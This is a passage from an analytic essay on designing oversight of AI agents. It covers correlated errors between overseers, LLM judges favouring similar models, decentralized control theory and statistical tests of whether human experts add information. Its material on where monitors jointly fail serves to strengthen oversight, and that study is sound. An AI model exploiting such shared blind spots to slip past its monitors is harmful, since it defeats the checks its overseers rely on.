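The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged. If a miss is scored as 1 and a catch as 0, each overseer's score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the covariance of the two scores is $P(\text{both miss}) - p^2$. The correlation $\phi$ is the covariance divided by the variance.

The results below use $p$ = 10 per cent. The values 0.41 and 0.60 come from an experiment on judging AI outputs, described in a later section.

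| $\phi$ | Both miss | Share of the first overseer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.41 | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The last column is $(1-p)(1-\phi)$. An overseer who catches nine in ten harmful acts overall may catch barely a third of the ones that matter, those another overseer has missed.

Overseers' misses can correlate even if the overseers don't copy or know each other, because they may find the same acts hard to judge. Suppose one harmful act in ten is well disguised, and each of two overseers misses 55 per cent of the disguised acts and 5 per cent of the rest, or 10 per cent overall. Even if they judge each act independently, they miss the same 3.25 per cent of harmful acts, more than three times the 1 per cent expected if their misses were uncorrelated. This corresponds to $\phi$ = 0.25.

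Giving one overseer a different sensor helps by changing which acts are hard for it to detect. If the tenth of acts disguised from one overseer does not overlap with the tenth disguised from the other, only 0.75 per cent of acts get past both. That is slightly better than if their misses were independent, even though neither overseer is more accurate than before.

A pair of overseers with a low correlation can still perform poorly. If each independently misses 40 per cent of harmful acts, both miss 16 per cent, which is a large improvement but may still be unacceptable. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity is relative, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI system can achieve it. They add that an average gain can hide failures in particular subgroups, and that complementarity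 can be measured only once the right answers are known. The correlation $\phi$ is also hard to measure, because estimating it requires harmful acts that both overseers judged, and an act that both missed may never come to light.

### The price of an extra objection

If either overseer can stop the agent, adding a second one also adds false alarms. Two overseers who each independently object to 5 per cent of harmless acts will together stop $1 - 0.95^2$ = 9.75 per cent of them. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms, but then a harmful act goes ahead if either overseer misses it.

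| Rule | Harmful acts missed | Harmless acts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 10% | 5% |
| Stop if either objects, independent errors | 1% | 9.75% |
| Stop only if both object, independent errors | 19% | 0.25% |
| Stop if either objects, correlation 0.60 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Stop only if both object, correlation 0.60 | 13.6% | 3.1% |

The last two rows use an assumed correlation of 0.60 for both misses and false alarms. Adding a second overseer changes both error rates less when the overseers' errors are correlated, because the second more often repeats the first's judgment.

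False alarms matter more when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a single overseer might miss 10 of them and stop 4,995 harmless actions. Adding a second, independent overseer that has the same error rates and can also stop actions would prevent 9 more harms but raise the number of harmless actions stopped to about 9,740, or about 530 extra stops for each extra harm prevented. If the overseers' misses had a correlation of 0.60 and their false alarms were independent, the second overseer would prevent only 3.6 more harms, at about 1,300 extra stops each. The extra stops are probably worthwhile for an agent that can wipe a hospital's records, but probably not for one that suggests film titles.

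A rule can also weight the evidence, for instance by stopping the agent on one strong objection or two weak ones. This can work better than both simpler rules, but only if the overseers report how sure they are and their confidence reflects how likely they are to be right.

### AI models make many of the same mistakes

The cheapest second overseer is usually another AI model. The evidence suggests that choosing one from a different company does less to make the overseers' errors independent than one might hope.

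*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The first had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer on average 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on HELM. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13 per cent and 33 per cent respectively.

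Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

This measure shows whether two models fail in the same way on questions they both get wrong, whereas $\phi$ concerns how often they fail together. Both matter when an overseer checks an agent by answering the question itself, because an error passes unnoticed only if the two give the same wrong answer. Suppose each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, 2.4 per cent of all answers are undetected mistakes. If the errors have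 a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 6.2 per cent.

Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers. The judging model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because good models agree a lot simply by being right. Two models with 90 per cent accuracy and independent errors would both be right, or both be wrong, on 82 per cent of questions. The measure takes the agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, as a share of the maximum possible:

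$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities models assign to each option as well as their final choices. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and results from a few models with a different architecture did not suggest that changing the architecture would be enough to restore diversity.

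In the same study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

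These findings are correlational and come from exam-style questions and models that existed by mid-2025, so they don't establish how often today's models would overlook the same harmful act in an agent's transcript. The models also received identical questions, so their shared errors came from how they processed the questions. Neither study tested whether models with different inputs would err more independently, though the example of the disguised acts gives a reason to expect that they would.

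### A proposed limit for human–AI teams

A paper from May 2026 proposes an exact answer to how much dependence is too much. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (a different group from the Guo and colleagues who described Blackwell's ordering), assume the following:

- The question has two possible answers.
- Each party's evidence amounts to one number, drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the right answer and whose width does not.
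- Each party reports an answer and a level of confidence based on that number.
- A rule turns the two answers and the two confidence levels into a team verdict. The parties do not discuss the case and come up with something new.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two parties' errors over all cases, including false alarms. According to the paper's main theorem, some rule of this kind beats the better party if and only if $\rho$ is below a threshold $\rho^*$. If both parties have the same accuracy $a$, and $a$ is not far above chance, then $\rho^*$ is roughly $a$.

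Part of the reasoning is sound and useful. Take any rule that accepts the answer when the parties agree and picks one of them when they don't. Its accuracy is

$$P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{disagree}) \times q,$$

where $q$ is the share of disagreements that the rule resolves correctly. The team beats its better member only if $q$ is larger than the share of disagreements in which that member is right. Tossing a coin yields the average of the two accuracies, which is never better than the better party. Something, usually confidence, must therefore indicate whom to believe.

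The exact bounds are harder to trust. For two parties with 80 per cent accuracy, the general formula for $\rho^*$ gives 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1, while the accompanying explanation gives 0.8. The paper restricts the formula to accuracies near chance, but works through examples at 75 and 80 per cent. Its formula for the best team accuracy gives 75 per cent for two parties who only flip coins. Its guaranteed minimum gain can come to about 20 percentage points when the better party is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, though the most the team could then gain is one point. An extended version contains the full derivations and may repair some of this, but as they stand, the formulas are not a safe basis for designing an oversight system.

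The data support a weaker claim, that less correlated errors went with larger gains. Across 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, pairs with an error correlation below the predicted threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. Pairs at or above the threshold gained 0.3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the people and the classifiers were sorting the same pictures, so the test provides little evidence about parties with different inputs.

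Under these definitions, the two parties can have different inputs. In the simplest case, a different sensor only lowers $\rho$. If two parties are each right 69 per cent of the time and the noise in their evidence is independent, adding their evidence together makes them right 76 per cent of the time.

Outside the theorem's symmetric model, however, a high $\rho$ does not rule out a gain. In the earlier two-test example, suppose 10 per cent of acts are harmful and each party has one of the tests. Each party, judging alone, always answers "harmless". They are wrong in exactly the same cases, so $\rho$ is 1, the highest possible value. Yet pooling the test results raises accuracy from 90 to 92.8 per cent. Rare harm and different tests, as in this example, are common in oversight.

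The example of the two random bits is even further from the model, which assumes that each party's evidence favours the right answer on its own. Neither bit alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. A high correlation between two overseers' verdicts is therefore a reason to doubt that a vote between them will help, but it is weak evidence about what they could achieve by sharing what they observed.

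### What happens as the inputs overlap

Rastogi and colleagues simulated a human and a machine with different inputs. Both had to predict the sum of ten independent features plus random noise. The human and machine both saw $z$ of the features, and each saw a different half of the rest. Each learned its own prediction rule from 8,000 examples. The researchers then combined the two predictions on 2,000 new cases, using the best possible weights for each case while keeping the result between the two predictions.

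Combining the two parties' predictions did better than either party alone at every plotted degree of overlap, though the advantage shrank as the overlap grew. Mixing the two predictions was usually best when the parties shared few features, but when they shared many, it was more often best to pick one prediction in each case and ignore the other.

These results are a ceiling, because nobody can choose the best weights for each case without already knowing the answer. The set-up is simple enough to work out what a plain average of the two predictions would achieve:

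| Shared features | Average squared error, either party alone | Plain average of the two | Someone who sees all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gain from averaging falls from 2.5 to 0.5 as the overlap grows, partly because each party also sees more features in total and so has less to learn from the other. The simulation changes both at once, so it does not isolate the effect of overlap.

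The first row also shows how much accuracy a poor combining rule can lose. With no shared features, each party predicts the sum of its own five, so the best estimate of the total is the sum of the two predictions, with an error of 1.0. Averaging them more than triples that error. Averaging suits two noisy readings of the same quantity, such as two thermometers in one room, but when each party sees a different part of the whole, the predictions have to be added. A rule that keeps the answer between the two predictions does not allow this.

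In a second experiment, the human had nine of the ten features and the machine had only the tenth, which the researchers blanked out in a varying share of cases. The combined error was lower when the machine's feature was present more often. An overseer with a single extra fact can therefore be useful, provided it is informative and usually available.

### Who can tell, and who can block

In the examples so far, either overseer could stop the agent. In an organisation, people differ in what they can do as well as in what they can see, and someone who sees a problem may have no authority to act on it. Control engineers have studied this for *discrete-event systems*, which move from one state to the next when something happens, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. Several supervisors watch the system and act without communicating. Each can observe only some events and block only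 some events. An event goes ahead unless a supervisor who can block it does so.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for such supervisors to keep a system within its rules. A central part of it is *co-observability*, which requires that whenever an event must be blocked, at least one supervisor who can block it can tell that it should be blocked. Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, restated the condition using Halpern and Moses's model of knowledge, so that some supervisor must know to block the event.

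In a three-state example, an agent wants to delete a local folder. An AI monitor can see whether server 1 holds a copy, and an employee can see whether server 2 does. Either can block the deletion. In the first case, the company's rule requires copies on both servers.

| State | Should the deletion go ahead? | Who can tell that it must be blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on both servers | yes | – |
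| Copy on server 1 only | no | the employee |
| Copy on server 2 only | no | the monitor |

The rule is co-observable. Neither overseer could enforce it alone, but together they stop every bad deletion without blocking any good ones, because each blocks the deletion when a copy is missing from the server they can see. If the employee lost the power to block, no one would stop the deletion in the second state, although she would still see the problem.

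Now suppose that one copy anywhere is enough.

| State | Should the deletion go ahead? | Who can tell that it must be blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy on server 1 only | yes | – |
| Copy on server 2 only | yes | – |
| No copy on either | no | nobody |

When there is no copy, the monitor sees that server 1 is empty and the employee sees that server 2 is empty. Either observation is also consistent with a copy on the other server, so neither overseer can rule out that the deletion is fine. Their sensors and powers are the same as before, and together they have enough information to identify the state, but neither can act on it alone.

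The formal definition excludes exactly this pattern. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, write it in terms of histories of events. Let $P_1(s)$ and $P_2(s)$ be what the two supervisors observe of a history $s$, and let $K$ be the set of permitted histories. For an event $\sigma$ that both can block and that could occur after a permitted history $s$, co-observability requires that

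$$P_1(s)=P_1(s'),\; P_2(s)=P_2(s''),\; s'\sigma \in K,\; s''\sigma \in K \;\Rightarrow\; s\sigma \in K.$$

In words, if each supervisor could mistake the actual history for one after which the event is allowed, the event must be allowed after the actual history too. When only one supervisor can block the event, only her possible mistake matters. The full theorem also requires that events no supervisor can block never lead out of the permitted set.

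Rudie and Willems showed that a computer can check co-observability for systems with finitely many states in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the system. This makes the check practical for a small, well-specified process, such as deciding who may approve a payment. An open-ended agent that browses the web has no complete list of states and events to check. The theory is also about guaranteeing that bad outcomes never happen. Overseers with noisy observations can only make those outcomes less likely, so error rates and correlations matter again.

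When the condition fails, one remedy is a stricter rule. In the second version of the folder example, the company could have the monitor block every deletion when server 1 has no copy. This is safe, but it also blocks deletions when server 2 has a copy. If the employee instead blocked every deletion when server 2 has no copy, that would also block deletions when server 1 has one. Each arrangement permits some deletions that the other blocks, and if both overseers block when in doubt, nothing gets deleted. Ricker and Rudie note that, in general, a set of permitted behaviours that is not co-observable need not contain a single largest co-observable subset.

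The other remedy is to let the overseers communicate. Komenda and Masopust point out in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some control problems have no solution unless supervisors share what they observe. In the folder example, the employee only needs to tell the monitor whether server 2 has a copy. The monitor can then block the deletion if neither server has one and allow it otherwise.

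## How can one test whether an overseer adds information?

A company seldom knows in advance whether an overseer can see something that its AI agent cannot. It may have to work this out from past cases, using the information the agent had, the overseer's decisions and the outcomes. Comparing the overseer's accuracy with the agent's doesn't show whether the overseer can see something the agent cannot.

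### Why lower accuracy proves little

Suppose an algorithm and two doctors predict how many days longer or shorter than average each patient will stay in hospital. The true figure is $X + U$. The patient's record contains $X$, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability. $U$ depends on something visible only at the bedside, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability, whatever $X$ is.

The algorithm reads the record and predicts $X$. Doctor A can tell what $U$ is, but she reads the record crudely, treating every positive $X$ as 1 and every negative $X$ as −1. Doctor B reads the record perfectly, notices nothing at the bedside, and adds or subtracts a day at random.

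| Who predicts | Average squared error alone | Lowest possible error when combined with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor A | 2 | 0 |
| Doctor B | 2 | 1 |

The doctors are equally inaccurate, and both do worse than the algorithm. But anyone who has the record can subtract Doctor A's crude reading of $X$ from her prediction and recover $U$ exactly, while Doctor B's prediction adds nothing to the record. The example simplifies one in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which shows that an algorithm can beat an informed expert even after the best linear correction of her predictions. Here, that correction would lower Doctor A's error only to 1.5.

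### Swapping predictions between look-alike cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test that can tell such doctors apart without a model of how they think. Write $X$ for the algorithm's inputs, $\hat Y$ for the expert's prediction and $Y$ for the outcome. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X,$$

meaning that once one knows the algorithm's inputs, the expert's prediction tells nothing more about the outcome. This is the condition for redundant observations again, with the expert's prediction in place of her observation. If it is false, her prediction contains information that no algorithm could extract from $X$, however sophisticated.

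The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical inputs, or inputs as close as possible, using each case at most once.
2. Count the expert's errors in the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times, say 1,000.
4. Find the share of shuffles that have fewer errors than the real data, settling ties by another coin toss. This share is, roughly, the p-value: how often an expert with no extra information would do this well by luck.

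If the expert knows nothing beyond $X$, the predictions for two look-alike patients differ only by chance, so the real assignment of predictions should do no better than the shuffled ones.

In an invented example, a doctor makes an error if she admits a patient who would have been fine at home, or sends home one who wasn't fine there.

| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Errors as recorded | Errors after a swap |
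|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | admitted, got worse | sent home, was fine | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | admitted, got worse | sent home, was fine | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | sent home, was fine | admitted, got worse | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | admitted, got worse | admitted, was fine | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | admitted, was fine | sent home, was fine | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made two errors in all. Swapping pair 4 or 5 doesn't change that count, because a swap matters only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ within the pair. That leaves three pairs and eight equally likely shuffles. Only the original arrangement, with no swaps, has as few as two errors. If ties are settled by coin toss, the p-value is 1/16, or about 6 per cent; more cautiously, counting the tie against the doctor gives 1/8. Three useful pairs are too few to be convincing. If there were ten and she got them all right, only one of the 1,024 shuffles would have as few errors.

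### Emergency physicians

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which turns nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

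The physicians seemed unnecessary if judged on accuracy alone. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of the bad outcomes, compared with 99 per cent for the physicians.

The swap test gave a different picture:

| Pairs tested | Pairs that could affect the result | Of those, pairs in which the physicians admitted the right patient | p-value |
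|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The two patients in each pair had identical inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. Of the 1,000 identical pairs, only 44 could affect the result, mainly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone. In 42 of those 44, the physicians admitted only the patient who had the bad outcome, so they evidently knew something that was not in the nine inputs. They may, for example, have known whether the patient took blood thinners, which affect the risk of severe bleeding but which the score leaves out.

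The two patients in each of these pairs had the same nine input values, so the result can't be explained by physicians processing those values better than the algorithm does. This makes the test unusually good at separating different information from different processing. It separates them less well when the pairs are only roughly alike, and not at all if the researchers match patients on the algorithm's score instead of its inputs.

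### What a positive or negative result leaves open

A positive result does not show that the overseer uses her information well. The physicians passed the test while admitting 76 per cent of the patients who turned out not to need admission. It also does not show that a person has to do the job. If blood thinners explain the result, the hospital could add a question about them to the form.

The decision can also affect the outcome. Only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure, so admission may itself have raised the chance of a recorded bad outcome. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters little here, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include readmissions, but these facts only reduce the problem.

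A negative result is weak evidence that the overseer knows nothing, because her decisions may not reflect what she knows. In the earlier drug example, a nurse who can see a rash but not the patient's record does best by never giving the drug. She then makes the same decision for every patient, so swapping decisions changes nothing and the test detects no information. But her observation is still valuable when combined with the agent's, and the test could detect this if the hospital recorded whether she saw a rash.

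### Groups that no algorithm in a class can sort

Exact matching requires a lot of data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. These groups are enough to show that physicians add information on average, but not to identify the patients for whom a physician's opinion is most useful. Exact matching doesn't work for X-rays, because no two images are identical.

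Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use larger groups. They begin by choosing a class of algorithms $\mathcal F$, such as every model the hospital could realistically deploy. A group of inputs $G$ is *indistinguishable* to that class, up to a small tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in G)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal F.$$

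Inside such a group, no algorithm in the class has predictions that rise and fall with the outcome by more than a trace. The cases may have quite different inputs, but the algorithms cannot usefully sort them. The researchers then check whether the expert's predictions covary with the outcome inside the group. If they do, she can sort cases that the algorithms can't, and a simple formula based on her prediction will do better there than any algorithm in the class. The reduction in average squared error is at least

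$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y \mid X \in G)^2 - 2\alpha.$$

For example, suppose half the cases in a group are positive, the expert calls half of them positive, and she is right 70 per cent of the time. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the best an algorithm can do is predict 50 per cent for everyone, with an error of 0.25. Using the expert's opinion lowers this to 0.21.

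The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms as the class and partial or complete collapse of the lung as the condition. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in 148 cases (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms gave a positive answer, so they could not separate the sick from the healthy. The radiologists could, to some extent:

| Who judges the 148 X-rays | Share of patients with the condition identified | Share of patients without it cleared |
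|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

These percentages fit a group of 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it. In such a group, the algorithms were right 106 times, two of the radiologists 107 times and the third 97 times. Handing these cases to a radiologist would therefore hardly increase the number of correct answers, and might reduce it. A radiologist's opinion is still informative, because when Radiologist 1 disagreed with the algorithms, the chance that the patient was healthy rose from 28 to 51 per cent, which could justify a second scan.

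The radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had, so the result shows that the radiologists processed the image differently from those eight algorithms. That difference might disappear if a ninth algorithm were added. The correct answer for each image was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the radiologists may have received credit for habits they share with their colleagues.

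In another of the researchers' tests, people and algorithms received different inputs. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms received only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The class of algorithms this time was infinite, containing every decision tree of up to five levels. A predictor built from such trees was right 72.2 per cent of the time, against 67.3 per cent for the best set of participants, but people's guesses were still informative within every group of photographs that the trees could not sort further. People may have noticed something the 33 features missed, or combined the features in a way that a shallow tree can't, but the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

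Larger groups are also easier to act on. Alur and colleagues used trees of up to three levels to reduce more than 5,000 possible combinations of the bleeding patients' characteristics to seven groups. A hospital can then decide for each group whether to ask a physician or rely on the score.

### How much the information is worth

Statistical dependence does not tell a company how much it stands to gain. Guo and colleagues, whose account of Blackwell's ordering came up earlier, measure the gain in payoffs. As before, $R(V)$ is the average payoff of someone who observes $V$ and makes the best possible decision. If $D$ stands for the decisions one party has already made, the extra value of a signal $V$ is

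$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

In the drug example, adding the nurse's observation to the agent's decisions is worth 3.2. The nurse's own decisions never vary, so they contain no information about the rash. Adding the agent's view to those decisions is worth 4.0, while adding it to her observation is worth 7.2. The measure relies on each party's decisions reflecting everything that party knows, which they don't do when they are too coarse.

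An evaluator can estimate the signal's value from data by training two models to predict the outcome, one from the decisions alone and one from the decisions and the signal. The evaluator then picks the best action under each model's predictions and compares the average payoffs on cases that neither model trained on. With images or long texts, a model can memorise individual cases and make the signal look more valuable than it is. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) deals with this by grouping similar inputs and checking the result on separate data.

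Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts which AI model helps people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, two of which had meaningless labels and rescaled values. One AI model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The models were about equally accurate, with an average error of about 14 per cent. By the measure, the six-feature model had more to add to people's own estimates. Ideal use of its predictions would have cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other model.

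Each participant priced 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The six-feature model reduced their error by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96. Both figures can exceed the ideal ones because the ideal figures are measured from the best possible use of people's first estimates, not from the estimates themselves. The measure ranked the models correctly, but the difference between them was small. The gap widened when the screen also highlighted the features where the model had most to add, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. The participants could see all six numbers but lacked an understanding of two of them.

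If people perform better after receiving AI help, that is also poor evidence that the help contained new information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from a case's inputs and the AI's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Real people can still benefit, because an explanation may help them process the information they already have. The same paper reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for highlighting random words.

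### When the overseer acts on what she knows

The physicians' decisions could be treated as predictions, but many overseers intervene to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the swap test to such overseers. The study covers advisers at Georgia State University, who met students regularly and also received computer-generated warnings about students at risk. One student told an adviser that a medical condition made it hard to walk far, and the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. Administrative data would not have revealed the need.

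Suppose that, among students with identical records, those whose adviser recommends a timetable get better grades. The adviser may have fitted the timetable to something the student told her. But the grades could also differ if she recommended timetables at random and they helped everyone equally, or if timetables did nothing and the students who asked for one would have done well anyway.

Schechtman and colleagues call an action *expertly targeted* only if it improves the outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it helps more because of that information. They prove that data on records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish this, however much data there is. Their proof constructs two causal models that produce identical statistics, although only one contains expert targeting. The data can show whether actions and outcomes remain dependent given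 the records. Expert targeting requires this dependence, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly.

An overseer's actions can also be negatively associated with good outcomes. Good predictions tend to match the outcomes they predict, but advisers often help students who are in trouble, so even useful help may be associated with low grades. The researchers therefore tested 20 kinds of intervention for both positive and negative associations, using data from 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five kinds had significant associations after correction for the number of tests. Helping a student develop a degree plan was associated with higher grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with enrolling for the next term. Correcting a timetable, scheduling an appointment and discussing problems with progress towards the degree were associated with lower grades.

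These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds were plausibly expertly targeted. That figure is better read as an upper limit for those five kinds, because if timetable recommendations pass the test as a whole, every one of them is counted. The corrected p-values were also only just below 0.05. However, the advisers' written comments do support the idea that they used information about money, family circumstances and career plans.

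The researchers did not have the warning system's past risk scores, so they matched students on the current term and what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser could therefore pass this version of the test by looking up last term's grades, even though an algorithm could have used those grades too.

### What to record

An organisation that wants to run these tests on its own overseers needs each overseer to record her judgement before she sees the AI's answer. Otherwise she may defer to the AI and leave out her own information, and nobody can count how often she would have been right when the AI was wrong. It also helps to record what she observed and how sure she is, since "approve" alone leaves out most of what she knows.

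The organisation also has to save the information each party had at the time. For an AI agent, this means the model version and the exact files, messages and tool results the agent received. A log reconstructed a year later may include facts the agent never had or omit facts it did have. For the overseer, a short note of where she got her information can show whether she had information the agent lacked or only interpreted the same material differently.

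Outcomes are the hardest data to get. If an overseer stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. The company can have someone who doesn't know the overseer's verdicts investigate a random sample of both blocked and approved actions.

Random samples contain few harmful actions if harm is rare. Even a perfect overseer needs at least five pairs of look-alike actions in which only one action is harmful to bring the p-value below 0.05, if ties count against her. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, finding five such pairs would take about 2,500 random pairs. Matching each known harmful action with a harmless one that has the same inputs requires fewer pairs. This doesn't bias the test, because an overseer with no extra information would be equally likely to object to either action in the pair.

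## Do people use the information that only they have?

People do use information that an AI system lacks, and some evidence suggests that it improves their decisions. They have more trouble combining it with the AI's prediction, because they have to work out how much of the prediction repeats what they already know. An experiment with radiologists gives the most detailed evidence of this.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

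In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers had them read X-rays under four conditions: alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the predictions and the history.

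The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and had access only to the image, not the patient's history. The history can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

Most of the radiologists (159) read each patient once, with 15 patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

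Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. They coded that answer as 0 or 1 and measured error as the gap between it and the probability a radiologist stated. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities in the central chest, including the heart. Radiologists who saw only the X-ray had an average error of 0.226.

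| Information added | Change in average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| AI prediction | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.001 | 0.005 |

The history reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent. The AI's predictions made no detectable difference to the error on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent.

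Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were in the middle of the range. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Extra information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the predictions.

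The benefit of the history is less certain than the main result suggests. The five experts had also read the histories, so a radiologist who had read them might agree with the experts more even if the histories made no one more accurate. When the researchers instead took the right answers from other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history had no detectable effect. When they took them from participants who had also seen the history, the benefit was larger than in the main analysis. Without a definitive test, it is hard to say which comparison is fairer, because radiologists get no credit for using the history well when the right answers are based on the X-ray alone. The history also had no detectable effect when the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases, or when they first corrected each radiologist's tendency to state probabilities too high or too low.

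### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how the radiologists used the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave it too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both drew on the same image.

A short calculation shows the effect of the error about independence. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of disease by a *likelihood ratio* for each independent piece of evidence. This ratio is the frequency of the evidence among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among those without it. Suppose 20 per cent of patients have the disease, so the odds are 1/4. The X-ray shows a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, which both the radiologist and the AI detect. The radiologist also reads a history that is three times as common among patients without the disease, so its ratio is 1/3.

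- The AI's odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, and it reports a probability of 50 per cent.
- The radiologist's odds are 1/4 × 4 × 1/3 = 1/3, or 25 per cent.

She then sees the AI's prediction. The AI has no evidence that she lacks, so she should stay at 25 per cent. But if she takes the prediction as independent evidence, she will reason that something raised the AI's odds from 1/4 to 1, and multiply her own odds by 4 as well. Her odds become

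$$\frac14 \times 4 \times \frac13 \times 4 = \frac43,$$

or 57 per cent. The factor of 4 for the shadow now appears twice.

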